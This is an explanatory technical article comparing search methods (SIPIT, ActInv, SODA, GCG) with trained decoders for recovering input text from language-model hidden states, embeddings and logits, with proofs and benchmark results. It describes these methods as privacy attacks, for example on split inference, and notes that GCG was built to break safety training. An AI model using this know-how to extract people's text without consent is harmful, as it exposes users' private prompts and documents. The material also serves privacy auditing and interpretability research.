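# Search versus trained decoders for recovering text from language model activations

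## What it means to invert an activation

A language model processes text by turning it into vectors, long lists of numbers called activations. Inverting an activation means recovering the text that produced it, or writing a text that would produce an activation close to it. This matters for privacy because companies store text as vectors in databases and pass activations between machines, and anyone who can invert a vector can read what somebody wrote. It also matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, because researchers want to describe the content of activations in words. The two main families of methods are per-target search, which runs a new search for a matching text for each vector, and trained decoders, which are networks that have learned from many examples to write text from any vector.

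### From text to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,256 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, then updates all the vectors in a series of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. Only the last token's hidden state depends on the whole text.

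For a given model and layer, h(x) is the activation that a text x produces. Computing h(x) takes one run of the model. Inverting an activation means finding the text that produced it. If the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and texts have one or two tokens, there are 3 + 9 = 12 possible texts. If hidden states have two coordinates, the last-token states of these texts are twelve points in a plane, and we can invert any of them by computing all twelve and looking up the match. With Llama 3's vocabulary and texts of 32 tokens, there are about 10^163 candidates, which is far too many to compute.

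The difficulty also depends on how much of the activation is available:

- A full hidden-state sequence holds the hidden state of every token position at one layer. In the toy example, the sequence for "ab" contains two points, and the first is the same point that "a" produces on its own.
- A single-vector target is one vector standing for a whole text. It may be the last token's hidden state, or the pooled embedding that a search engine stores for a document.
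- A direction stands for a concept and has no text of its own. The usual recipe takes the mean activation over prompts that show some trait and subtracts the mean over prompts that do not.

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, which is called steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting activations. Real prompts produce only isolated points in activation space, and steering moves the activations to points between them. For these targets, a method can at best find a text whose activations are close to the target, or one that describes the concept the added direction represents.

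### Two ways to solve the problem

Search treats each target t as a new optimization problem:

x̂ = argmin over x of d(h(x), t)

Here d is a measure of distance, such as the Euclidean distance or one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The search proposes a text, runs the model on it, measures how far the result is from t, and proposes another text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) wrote the problem in this form for text embeddings in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* and pointed out that nobody can enumerate all the texts. A usable search has to find the right one after trying only a tiny fraction of them.

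To build a trained decoder, one runs a large collection of texts through the model, keeps the pairs of activation and text, and fits the weights φ of a second network so that the true texts become as probable as possible:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average of log p(x | h(x); φ)

Given a new target t, the decoder samples a text from p(x | t; φ*), one token at a time. It doesn't compute the distance d, so it can write a fluent text whose activation is far from t. Only a re-encoding check, which runs the text back through the original model, will reveal the error. The decoder's output also depends on both the vector and patterns in the training text. When the decoder can't recover a name or date from the vector, it tends to supply a common one.

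Morris and colleagues describe this training as amortizing the search into the weights of a network. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term's use in machine learning to variational inference, a technique for approximating probability distributions. The idea applies to any large set of similar problems, because their solutions share structure and a network can learn to go straight from a problem to its solution. In one of Amos's examples, a network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. If training takes C units of compute, each search takes s and each run of the decoder takes r, the decoder uses less compute in total after C / (s − r) targets.

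That example concerns continuous quantities, where a slightly wrong answer is still nearly right, whereas text is discrete. Amos also observes that full amortization tends to work best when solutions are predictable, the space of answers is fairly small and the problems do not vary too widely. Text recovery does not clearly meet any of these conditions. One remedy is what Amos calls a semi-amortized model, which keeps using the objective while it produces its answer. Hybrids of decoder and search are of this type.

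The two methods also need different access to the original model. A search needs access during inversion, at least enough to submit a text and get back its activation. If it follows gradients, it also needs the model's weights. A trained decoder needs only the activation during inversion, but someone must have queried the model earlier to collect pairs of texts and activations for training. These pairs can be cheap to collect. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each through OpenAI's service cost $35 at 2023 prices. However, what the decoder learns is specific to one model, one layer and one body of text, whereas a search has no training data that new inputs could differ from.

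### Why two prompts almost never share a state

If two texts produced the same activation, no method could tell from it which one was the source. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models have this property with probability one, meaning that different prompts get different last-token hidden states. There were good reasons to doubt this, because normalization discards the scale of a vector and attention blends many vectors into one.

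The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window. Every component must be real-analytic, which means it equals its Taylor series near each point. Softmax, the GELU activation function and standard layer normalization all qualify. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

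The proof fixes two prompts x and x′ and looks at the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖h(x; θ) − h(x′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide at exactly the weights where g is zero. Since g is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the construction reduces the network to its token and position vectors. If the last tokens match and the difference comes earlier, it sets an attention head so that the last position copies from the first place where the prompts diverge. Randomly drawn weights therefore avoid a collision between any given pair with probability one, and because a context window admits only finitely many prompts, the same holds for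 all pairs at once. Training preserves this result because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero.

The result covers weights as they typically arise, so it cannot guarantee that any particular model is free of collisions. For example, a model that gives two tokens the same embedding vector will have collisions. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved a similar theorem for every layer and noted that such proofs don't cover gradient clipping, low-precision updates or, strictly speaking, networks with the ReLU activation function. Large training runs routinely use clipping and low precision, so experiments largely have to settle whether real models have collisions.

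Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed corpus and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted any distance below 10^−6 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. This is strong evidence that ordinary prompts don't collide, but the tests covered only a tiny fraction of possible pairs. The one-token prompts of Gemma3-1B alone form over 34 billion pairs.

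### A unique answer may still be out of reach

Injectivity means that the search problem has one exact solution, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Given the full sequence of hidden states, an algorithm called SIPIT can recover the tokens one by one. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for the last token's state alone to future work. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extended the theorem from hidden states to output probabilities. They showed that, given unlimited data, a concealed system prompt is the single best fit for the responses a model writes under it, but they do not know how to solve the resulting search perfectly.

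*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) defines a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse mapping with a realistic amount of compute, which Badger sets at around 96 hours on a V100 GPU. Small language models fail this test. Decoders trained on the last-token state of a small transformer recovered 5.0 percent of the tokens in 512-token inputs, barely more than the 4.7 percent they recovered from an untrained transformer. They recovered 33.5 percent from a transformer trained specifically to store its input. Badger concludes that ordinary language models retain little of their input. Although the practical result is much the same for anyone trying to recover the text, the theorem suggests the narrower conclusion that whatever information remains is in a form that a decoder of this size, trained with this much compute, could not learn to use.

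The theorem concerns real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round, so a stored vector has finitely many bits. A vector with n coordinates of b bits each can take at most 2^(nb) values, so it can uniquely identify texts of at most nb / log₂|V| tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as roughly 1,931 tokens for 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits and Llama 3's vocabulary. If a model accepts prompts longer than the limit, some of them must share a stored vector.

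Some prompts are much harder than others to tell apart by their final states. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model's positional signals fade with distance, the final states of a text and the same text with its last token repeated get closer as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference for strings of repeated digits came near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. In exact arithmetic the states still differ, so this does not contradict the injectivity theorem.

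On more ordinary text, moderate rounding does little harm. Von Strauss found no collisions at 16-bit precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but there only the weights are rounded, and the output vectors can still take finely spaced values. Von Strauss also gives an exact tolerance. If the closest two states in a set of prompts are a distance m apart, every prompt stays distinguishable as long as each state moves by less than m/2.

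### Scoring a recovered text

Some scores compare the proposed text with the true text, and others compare their activations. Exact match is the share of texts recovered with every token right. Token F1 combines precision, the share of proposed tokens that occur in the true text, with recall, the share of true tokens that occur in the proposed text. It ranges from 0 to 100 and does not depend on token order. BLEU, a machine translation score on the same scale, counts matching runs of consecutive words, so it also rewards correct order.

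Two measures compare activations. Embedding similarity is the cosine between the target and the activation of the proposed text, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The residual is the distance between them, ‖t − h(x̂)‖. Neither measure requires the true text, so a search can use both as it runs. Because the map from text to activations is injective, a residual of zero means the proposed text matches the true text, but a small nonzero residual does not guarantee a match.

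An example from Morris and colleagues shows that a guess can have nearly the same embedding as the true text and still get important facts wrong. The true sentence introduces Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. One of their method's intermediate guesses is almost word for word the same, but gives his birth as 18 August 1954 in "Egeland". Its embedding similarity is 0.99. Of the guess's 16 words, 13 occur among the 15 true ones, which gives a token F1 of 84. Exact match is zero, and the errors fall on the two facts that would best identify the man. The next guess corrects both and lacks only a comma, but its similarity still rounds to 0.99. On passages averaging 81 tokens, the method's strongest setting reached a mean similarity of 0.99 and recovered 8 percent of the texts exactly.

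## Search with a hidden state for every token

Search is easiest when the target is a full sequence of hidden states, one for each token. In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. The server therefore receives the full sequence, although the text never leaves the device. A leaked cache, or an interface that returns a model's internal states, could expose similar data.

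### One token at a time

The hidden state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. If the first t − 1 tokens are known, only the token at position t remains to be found. The search appends each token of the vocabulary in turn, runs the model, and checks which one reproduces the observed state. It then adds that token to the known text and moves on to position t + 1.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown text is "cab". There are 27 possible texts of three tokens. The search runs the model on "a", "b" and "c", and the state for "c" matches the first observed state. It then runs the model on "ca", "cb" and "cc", and the last state for "ca" matches the second observed state. Finally, it runs the model on "caa", "cab" and "cac", and the last state for "cab" matches the third. This takes at most nine trials. In general, a text of T tokens takes at most T × |V| trials,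 although there are |V|^T possible texts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, but the search needs at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 trials.

The shortcut doesn't work when only the last token's state is available, because that vector depends on all 20 unknown tokens. It also fails for models with bidirectional attention, because every state then depends on tokens the search hasn't reached.

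*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) used this argument to recover prompts some months before Nikolaou and colleagues published SIPIT. Computers round after every operation, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same text can produce slightly different states. A search that requires an exact match may reject the true token. Thomas and colleagues therefore accepted the first token whose state came within a threshold distance of the target, and took the closest token if none did.

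They tuned the threshold on 50 prompts and then tested the search on 1,000 others, each cut to at most 50 tokens, at six layers of two models. The search recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma-2-2B-IT and between 99.7 and 100 percent of them from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the layer. To save time, it tried tokens in order of their probability under a language model. The rare failures occurred mostly because a wrong token fell under the threshold before the search reached the true one.

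### How SIPIT chooses which token to try

SIPIT also tests one token at a time, but it uses gradients to decide the order. A gradient shows how to change a continuous quantity to reduce an error, whereas tokens are discrete. SIPIT gets around this with a proxy, a vector e that takes the place of the next token's embedding and need not equal the embedding of any real token. Write π for the text recovered so far and ĥ for the observed state at the current position. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

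1. Run the model on π followed by the proxy, and compute the loss L(e) = ½‖h(π, e) − ĥ‖².
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to e and move e a small step downhill.
3. Find the untried token whose embedding lies nearest to e.
4. Run the model on π followed by that token. If the resulting state is within a tolerance ε of ĥ, add the token to π and go on to the next position.
5. If it isn't, cross the token off and return to step 1.

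To keep the proxy stable, Nikolaou and colleagues cap the gradient's length at 1 and move the proxy onto the nearest untried token's embedding after every 50 proposals.

The gradient affects only the order of the trials. SIPIT never tries a token twice, so even with useless gradients it would reach the true token within |V| trials. Injectivity ensures, with probability one, that no other token passes an exact test. Together these guarantee exact recovery in at most T × |V| trials. This bound doesn't cover running time, and each gradient-guided trial takes more compute than a random one because it also needs a backward pass and a ranking of the vocabulary.

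The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published stops at the first token under its threshold, much as SIPIT does. Nikolaou and colleagues, however, distinguish SIPIT partly by saying that the earlier method must score every token before it commits to one. The two methods actually differ in the order in which they try tokens, and SIPIT has a proof that it recovers the text exactly.

### How much noise the search can tolerate

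The observed states may contain errors, for example because someone rounded them or added noise to protect the text. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still succeeds if the errors are small enough. For a known prefix π, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens:

Δ = min over v ≠ v′ of ‖h(π, v) − h(π, v′)‖

If the error in the observed state is smaller than Δ/2, the true token's state is closer to the observed state than any other candidate's state is. By the triangle inequality, two candidates' states that were both within Δ/2 of the observed state would be less than Δ apart, and the definition of Δ rules that out.

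For example, suppose that after some prefix the states for a, b and c lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). The closest two are 3 apart, so the true token remains the nearest candidate if the error is shorter than 1.5. If the true token is a and noise moves the observed state to (0, 1.4), the distance is 1.4 to a and 1.6 to c. With a tolerance of ε = 1.45, only a passes the test. With ε = 2, c passes too, and the search accepts whichever of them it tries first. To guarantee that the search accepts the true token, ε must be at least as large as the error and smaller than Δ/2.

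Nobody knows Δ in advance, and computing it requires running the model on every candidate. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance ε and raising it only when no token passes, or choosing ε from states whose text is known. Another option is to run every candidate and take the one whose hidden state is nearest the target, which needs no tolerance but loses the time saved by using the gradient.

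The half-gap rule resembles the tolerance that von Strauss derived for whole prompts, but here the gap is measured only among the continuations of a single prefix. This gap is at least as large as the gap over all prompts, and probably often larger. Von Strauss also applied the rule to rounding. Rounding each of a vector's d coordinates to the nearest multiple of δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2 and the whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. If the smallest gap is m, the states stay distinct when δ < m/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, d is 4,096, so the condition is δ < m/64. The measured gaps were consistent with this condition at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the condition failed in the deeper layers, where von Strauss found colliding prompts.

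Those collisions were between last-token states. A search that has the state for every token could still separate two such prompts if they differ at an earlier token. If two candidate tokens share a rounded state at one position, the search can keep both and use the next position's state to choose between them, because that state depends on which of the two came before it.

### Accuracy and speed in tests

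Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random strings of tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one A100 GPU. The same search in random order also recovered every prompt, but took 3,890 seconds, about 139 times as long.

The third method in the comparison, Hard Prompts, recovered nothing in 6,133 seconds. It uses gradients to find text prompts for models that handle both images and text, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its image-matching objective with the distance between hidden states. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about gradient methods in general, and others have since done much better on hidden states.

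On GPT-2 prompts of 100 tokens, SIPIT again recovered everything. It took 146 seconds for text from GPT-2's training data, 129 seconds for Wikipedia text and 107 seconds for random tokens. That is 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per token, close to the 1.4 seconds for 20-token prompts, so the total time grew roughly in proportion to length over this range. The times rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, even though testing a candidate against a deeper layer means running more of the model.

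Vocabulary size matters more. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SIPIT on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in FP4, a 4-bit number format. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each model. At each position, it tried an average of about 61 of Mistral's 32,000 tokens (0.19 percent) and 269 of Llama's 128,255 (0.21 percent). Prompts took an average of 112 seconds each on Mistral and 549 on Llama. The gradient cuts the number of trials by a factor of several hundred, but a vocabulary four times as large still takes about four times as many trials.

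The FP4 experiment shows that SIPIT works on quantized models. Nikolaou and colleagues present it as a test of robustness to noise, but it doesn't show how much unexpected error in the target SIPIT can withstand. Quantizing the weights changes the model itself, so if the search runs its candidates through the same quantized model, the candidate states contain the same distortion as the target.

The search does much worse with a limited number of iterations and an imperfect copy of the model. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) wrote their own version of SIPIT and stopped it after 32, 64 or 128 iterations per token. When it reaches the limit, their version returns the best candidate so far, so exact recovery is no longer guaranteed. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports the result for one setting of the same experiment. The attacker had the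 public weights of GPT-2's first three layers, but the target states came from a copy that the client had trained further. With 128 iterations per token, SIPIT recovered 43.77 percent of the 32-token documents exactly. The iteration limit and the mismatch in weights could both have contributed to the failures.

Even a low error rate per token leaves errors in most long documents. Politis and Pappas also built a search that keeps the two best partial texts at each position and extends each with up to 32 likely tokens. Using the activations after GPT-2's sixth layer, it recovered 94.20 percent of tokens but only 13.71 percent of complete documents. If errors were independent across tokens, about 15 percent of 32-token documents (0.942^32) would have no errors, close to the observed share.

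### Optimizing a vector before choosing a token

SIPIT tests a real token after every gradient step. A search can instead optimize continuous vectors and turn them into tokens only at the end. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest with ActInv, a method developed for split inference. ActInv optimizes the embeddings of all positions together for 2,000 steps, then replaces each one with the nearest token embedding. Across ten Qwen3 and Falcon models, the text it recovered from general questions and medical dialogues had a precision of 96 to 100 percent and a recall of 92 to nearly 100 percent.

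Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv also needs less computation than SIPIT for long texts. For a text of n tokens and K iterations, they estimate that computation grows as Kn² for ActInv and Kn³ for SIPIT. This comparison assumes that SIPIT recomputes the growing prefix on every trial. Because attention is causal, a new candidate token can't change anything computed for the tokens before it, so a search can store those results and reuse them, as Thomas and colleagues did in their own search. A trial at position t then takes computation on the order of t, and the total grows as Kn² for both methods.

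ActInv does not inherit SIPIT's guarantee, although Fan and colleagues suggest that it does. The injectivity theorem applies to texts, but ActInv searches over arbitrary vectors. Several sets of vectors might reproduce the same hidden states. The tokens nearest to the set that ActInv finds may not be the true ones, and ActInv doesn't test them.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) work through the positions one at a time, as SIPIT does. At each position they optimize the proxy until its loss falls below a threshold or they reach K steps. They then take the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the proxy, run the model on each, nearest first, and commit to the first that reproduces the observed state within a tolerance. If none does, they commit to the nearest token.

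They tested three settings on GPT-2 Small, using last-layer states of 10-token prompts from C4, a collection of web text:

| Setting | Step budget K | Candidate window C | Prompts | Exact match | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the rise from 66.9 to 97.5 percent mainly to the wider candidate window. However, the step budget also doubled, and another of their experiments suggests that the extra steps helped. With the window held at 2,000 tokens, exact match rose from about 14 percent at 250 steps to 84 percent at 2,000 steps. Widening the window to 10,000 tokens, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, seems to account for the rest of the gain.

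They also ran the published SIPIT code on 100 prompts, using the same hardware as for their own method. SIPIT recovered all the prompts at 0.65 seconds per token. Their method recovered 73 percent at 17.8 seconds per token in its baseline setting and 96 percent at 30.6 seconds in its high-accuracy setting, so SIPIT was between 27 and 47 times faster. SIPIT was faster mainly because the proxy often comes close enough to identify the token long before its loss reaches the threshold. SIPIT tests nearby tokens along the way and stops at the first match, whereas their method continues to refine the vector. If a position is difficult, SIPIT can search the whole vocabulary, but their method has to guess once it exhausts its window.

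### Which tokens fail

In the baseline setting, Słowikowski and Majewski counted 542 wrong tokens across 450 prompts. The most frequent were common words and punctuation, including "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Among the wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, which is how GPT-2 marks the start of a word. Names, digits and technical terms were rarely wrong.

Their explanation is that the embeddings of common function words lie close together and point in nearly the same direction, so a small error in the proxy is enough to make the wrong word the nearest. Rarer tokens have more space around them. If this is right, the method has the most trouble with words that are easy to guess from context, and most easily recovers the sensitive parts of a text, such as names and numbers. It might also help explain why SIPIT inverted random tokens faster than ordinary prose, since function words are only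 a tiny part of the vocabulary from which random strings are drawn.

The raw counts are weaker evidence for this explanation than they first appear. Function words are common in any English text, and most English words begin with a space token, so both would appear often in a list of errors even if every token were equally likely to fail. A failure rate for each type of token would be more informative. Many of the 542 errors may also result from earlier ones. At an exact-match rate of 66.9 percent, about 149 prompts failed, with an average of 3.6 wrong tokens each. Once the search picks a wrong token, it tests every later candidate after the wrong prefix, so even the true token may no longer match.

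### Finding the first error without the true text

The same chain of errors makes mistakes easy to detect. After choosing a token, Słowikowski and Majewski run the model on the text recovered so far and compute the mean squared difference between the new state and the observed one, which is a re-encoding check at a single position. They then sum these residuals from the first position onwards.

In a batch of 2,000 prompts, the running total for correctly recovered texts stayed at around 10^−11, about as close to zero as rounding errors allow. When the search chose a wrong token, the total jumped at that position and kept climbing. By the end of the ten tokens, the totals for incorrect recoveries were about ten orders of magnitude larger than those for correct ones. An attacker, or someone auditing a system for leaks, can therefore tell whether a recovery is correct and where it first went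 wrong without seeing the original text.

Residuals after the first error are harder to interpret. The observed states come from the true prefix and the recomputed ones from a wrong prefix, so even a correct token can leave a large residual. To check the later tokens, the search would have to return to the first error, correct it and continue from there.

Słowikowski and Majewski present this signal as a benefit of committing to each token only once, and argue that SIPIT gives it up for speed. But SIPIT measures the distance between the same two states every time it tests a token. The full version accepts a token only if that distance is within the tolerance, so accepted tokens never have large residuals. In a version with a limited budget, the distance for the best candidate could give the same kind of warning.

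The separation of ten orders of magnitude also depends on having an exact copy of the model and no noise in the target. Noise raises the residual of a correct text and narrows the separation. By the half-gap rule, the true token can still be identified if the prefix is correct and the error at that position is smaller than Δ/2, because the true token's distance from the observed state is then below Δ/2 and every other token's distance is above it.

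## Search from a single vector or an output

With only the last token's hidden state, a search can't confirm tokens one at a time. To recover "cab" from the earlier example, it has to try all three tokens together and compare the resulting hidden state with the given one. That leaves 27 possible texts to search, whereas confirming each token separately takes at most nine trials.

Nikolaou and colleagues left this problem to future work, and more recent attempts have trained decoders instead of searching. *Rep2Text* (2025) notes that an earlier search needed the states of all tokens, and it trains a decoder instead. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trains its decoder on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and single states. Most of the evidence on joint search comes from a related problem, where the target is the model's output rather than a hidden state. Given a prompt, a model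 assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Like the last hidden state, the logits form a single vector that depends on the whole prompt.

Hu and colleagues proved that the injectivity theorem also holds for output probabilities, so this target also has only one exact solution. Their proof requires a set of weights under which two given prompts have different outputs, and they constructed it by making a different token the most probable for each prompt.

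A model's output text is a much weaker clue to its input. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, give an example from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model continues both "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" and a string of nonsense with "You should be ashamed of yourself".

### Swapping tokens

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 to find prompts that break a model's safety training. GCG starts from a random text and improves it by changing one token at a time. A text of T tokens has about T × |V| possible swaps, where |V| is the vocabulary size. That is too many to test at every step, so GCG uses a gradient to choose which ones to try.

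*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that activates chosen features, explains how a discrete text can have a gradient. The text becomes a matrix X with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is "one-hot", with a 1 in the column of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying X by the embedding matrix gives the same vectors as looking them up, but multiplication has a derivative. One backward pass therefore gives a matrix G, the gradient of the loss L with respect to X. If position i now holds token u, the estimated effect of replacing it with token v is

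ΔL ≈ G[i, v] − G[i, u]

Suppose the current token is a, and its row of G reads 0.2 for a, −1.1 for b and −0.4 for c. Changing a to b should lower the loss by about 1.3, and changing it to c by about 0.6. GCG then repeats these steps:

1. Compute G for the current text.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the lowest gradient.
3. Build a batch of candidate texts, each with one random position changed to a random token from its list.
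4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the best.

The estimate is accurate for very small changes to X, but a swap replaces one embedding with another that may be far away. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, found signs that the estimate helps little. They used CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in the same space, and searched for texts whose vectors matched a given image's vector. GCG came close to its best prompt within about 25 of its 3,000 steps and then barely improved. A search that chose swaps at random did about as well.

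One likely reason for such stalls is that the search reaches a local minimum, a text that no single swap improves. Suppose the true text is "ca" and the current guess is "bb". If "ab", "cb", "ba" and "bc" are all farther from the target than "bb", a search that accepts only improvements stops there, because it would have to change both tokens at once to reach the answer. Skapars and colleagues report a GCG result that looks like this: for "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?", it returned "Did Brad swimming MOV die?", with the opening right and the rest wrong.

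### Mixing tokens

The other main design lets the search move between tokens gradually. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, applied it to sentence embeddings. They gave each position i a vector zᵢ with one number for each token in the vocabulary, and replaced the token's embedding with a weighted average of all the token embeddings:

êᵢ = Σ over v of softmax(zᵢ/τ)ᵥ × eᵥ

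With a vocabulary of a, b and c, a position might hold a mixture of 70 percent a, 20 percent b and 10 percent c. This is called a continuous relaxation because the search can adjust the percentages smoothly, following the gradient at all positions at once. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the mixture is on its leading token. At the end, the search picks the token with the largest percentage at each position.

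The model was never trained on mixed embeddings, and a mixture that reproduces the target may no longer do so once it is converted to text. Searching directly over embedding vectors has the same problem. ActInv searches this way, but it has a separate state to match at each position. With a single target vector, errors at different positions can offset one another.

### SODA step by step

Skapars and colleagues built their algorithm, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), on the same relaxation. Its variables form a matrix Z with a row for each position, so it has to know or guess the length of the text in advance. Z starts at zero, which gives every token equal weight. SODA then repeats the following steps, here with the settings for TinyStories-33M:

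1. Turn Z into mixtures with τ = 0.05, run the model on them, and measure the distance between the resulting logits and the target logits.
2. Compute the gradient g of this distance with respect to Z, and update two running averages, m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.995v + 0.005g².
3. Update the variables and shrink them by a tenth: Z ← 0.9 × (Z − 0.065 × m/(√v + 10^−8)).
4. Take the top token at each position and run the model on this real text. If its logits match the target up to numerical error, return the text.
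5. Every 50 steps, reset m and v to zero. Every 1,500 steps, also replace Z with small random numbers.

The two averages come from Adam, a standard optimizer that smooths the gradient and scales each variable's step by the typical size of its gradient. The shrinking in step 3, called decay, removes more than half of an entry's value in seven steps if the gradient updates no longer increase it, so an early guess can't remain the largest entry for long without further increases.

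Standard Adam also corrects the averages for having started at zero. SODA omits this correction, which makes the steps after each reset longer. If the gradient stays constant, the first step is 1.4 times the corrected length and the twelfth is about three times the corrected length. The regular resets may therefore carry the search out of a local minimum. If they don't, the search starts again from new values of Z, up to 66 times in a run of 100,000 steps.

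Step 4 checks real tokens by re-encoding them, so SODA can distinguish a solution from a mixture that merely fits well. The search can also stop as soon as the highest-weighted tokens are correct, even if the mixtures have not yet converged to them.

### Accuracy on random and natural text

The main test used 10,000 strings of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten. SODA recovered 79.5 percent of the strings exactly from TinyStories-33M when given all the logits for a single next token. Skapars and colleagues ran several other searches on the same task. PIA searches over embedding vectors and then tests nearby tokens. PEZ, which Nikolaou and colleagues tested as Hard Prompts, also moves a continuous vector, but computes each gradient at the nearest real token. ARCA resembles GCG and works through the positions in order.

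| Search | Where it computes gradients | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Token mixtures | 79.5% |
| Plain embedding search | Arbitrary vectors | 24.6% |
| SODA's relaxation with standard Adam | Token mixtures | 23.4% |
| PIA | Arbitrary vectors | 19.7% |
| PEZ | Real tokens | 14.1% |
| GCG | Real tokens | 11.8% |
| ARCA | Real tokens | 10.1% |

SODA's exact-match rate is four times that of PIA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and just over three times that of the plain embedding search. Skapars and colleagues gave GCG about 490,000 forward passes so that its running time would be similar to SODA's. A trained logit inverter recovered 3.9 percent.

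The methods that compute gradients at real tokens did worst, which suggests that intermediate points offer better guidance. But the relaxation alone doesn't explain SODA's lead, because with standard Adam it did no better than the plain embedding search. When the other components were removed one at a time, exact match fell to 20.0 percent without decay, 44.2 percent without the resets, and 45.5 percent with Adam's usual correction restored. Without decay, therefore, neither the resets nor the omission of Adam's correction helped.

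SODA recovered natural text more often than random strings, with exact matches for 87.6 percent of inputs from Reddit and 95.7 percent of inputs from the children's stories on which the model had trained. Skapars and colleagues suggest that a model's outputs carry more information about text it learned to predict. When they added a penalty for improbable text to the loss, exact match fell to 75.3 percent on random strings but rose to 98.1 percent on the stories. They describe the effect as minimal, although it removed more than half of the remaining failures on the stories.

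When SODA had the full logits, every text it accepted was the true one. In a separate test on random inputs of one to five tokens, it accepted nothing when it searched for texts of the wrong length. When SODA had only the model's first output token instead of the logits, 98.2 percent of the texts it accepted for inputs of up to three tokens were wrong. That figure fell to 15.0 percent with 25 output tokens and zero with 50.

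Two logits for a single output token were also enough to remove every false positive in that test, while one logit left 78.6 percent. This is partly because there are about 127 trillion three-token strings, and a 32-bit number can take only about 4 billion values. One such number can't distinguish all the strings, but two have enough possible combinations to do so.

### How length and vocabulary affect the search

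SODA always found two-token inputs in fewer than 1,000 steps, although 100,000 random guesses would cover only 0.004 percent of the possible inputs of that length. It found 90 percent of four-token inputs within 1,000 steps and 98.4 percent within 10,000. It also found 94.7 percent of five-token inputs within 10,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues describe the number of steps as growing exponentially with input length, though it grows far more slowly than the number of possible texts. For inputs of nine or ten tokens, the search may run for thousands of steps before it makes visible progress.

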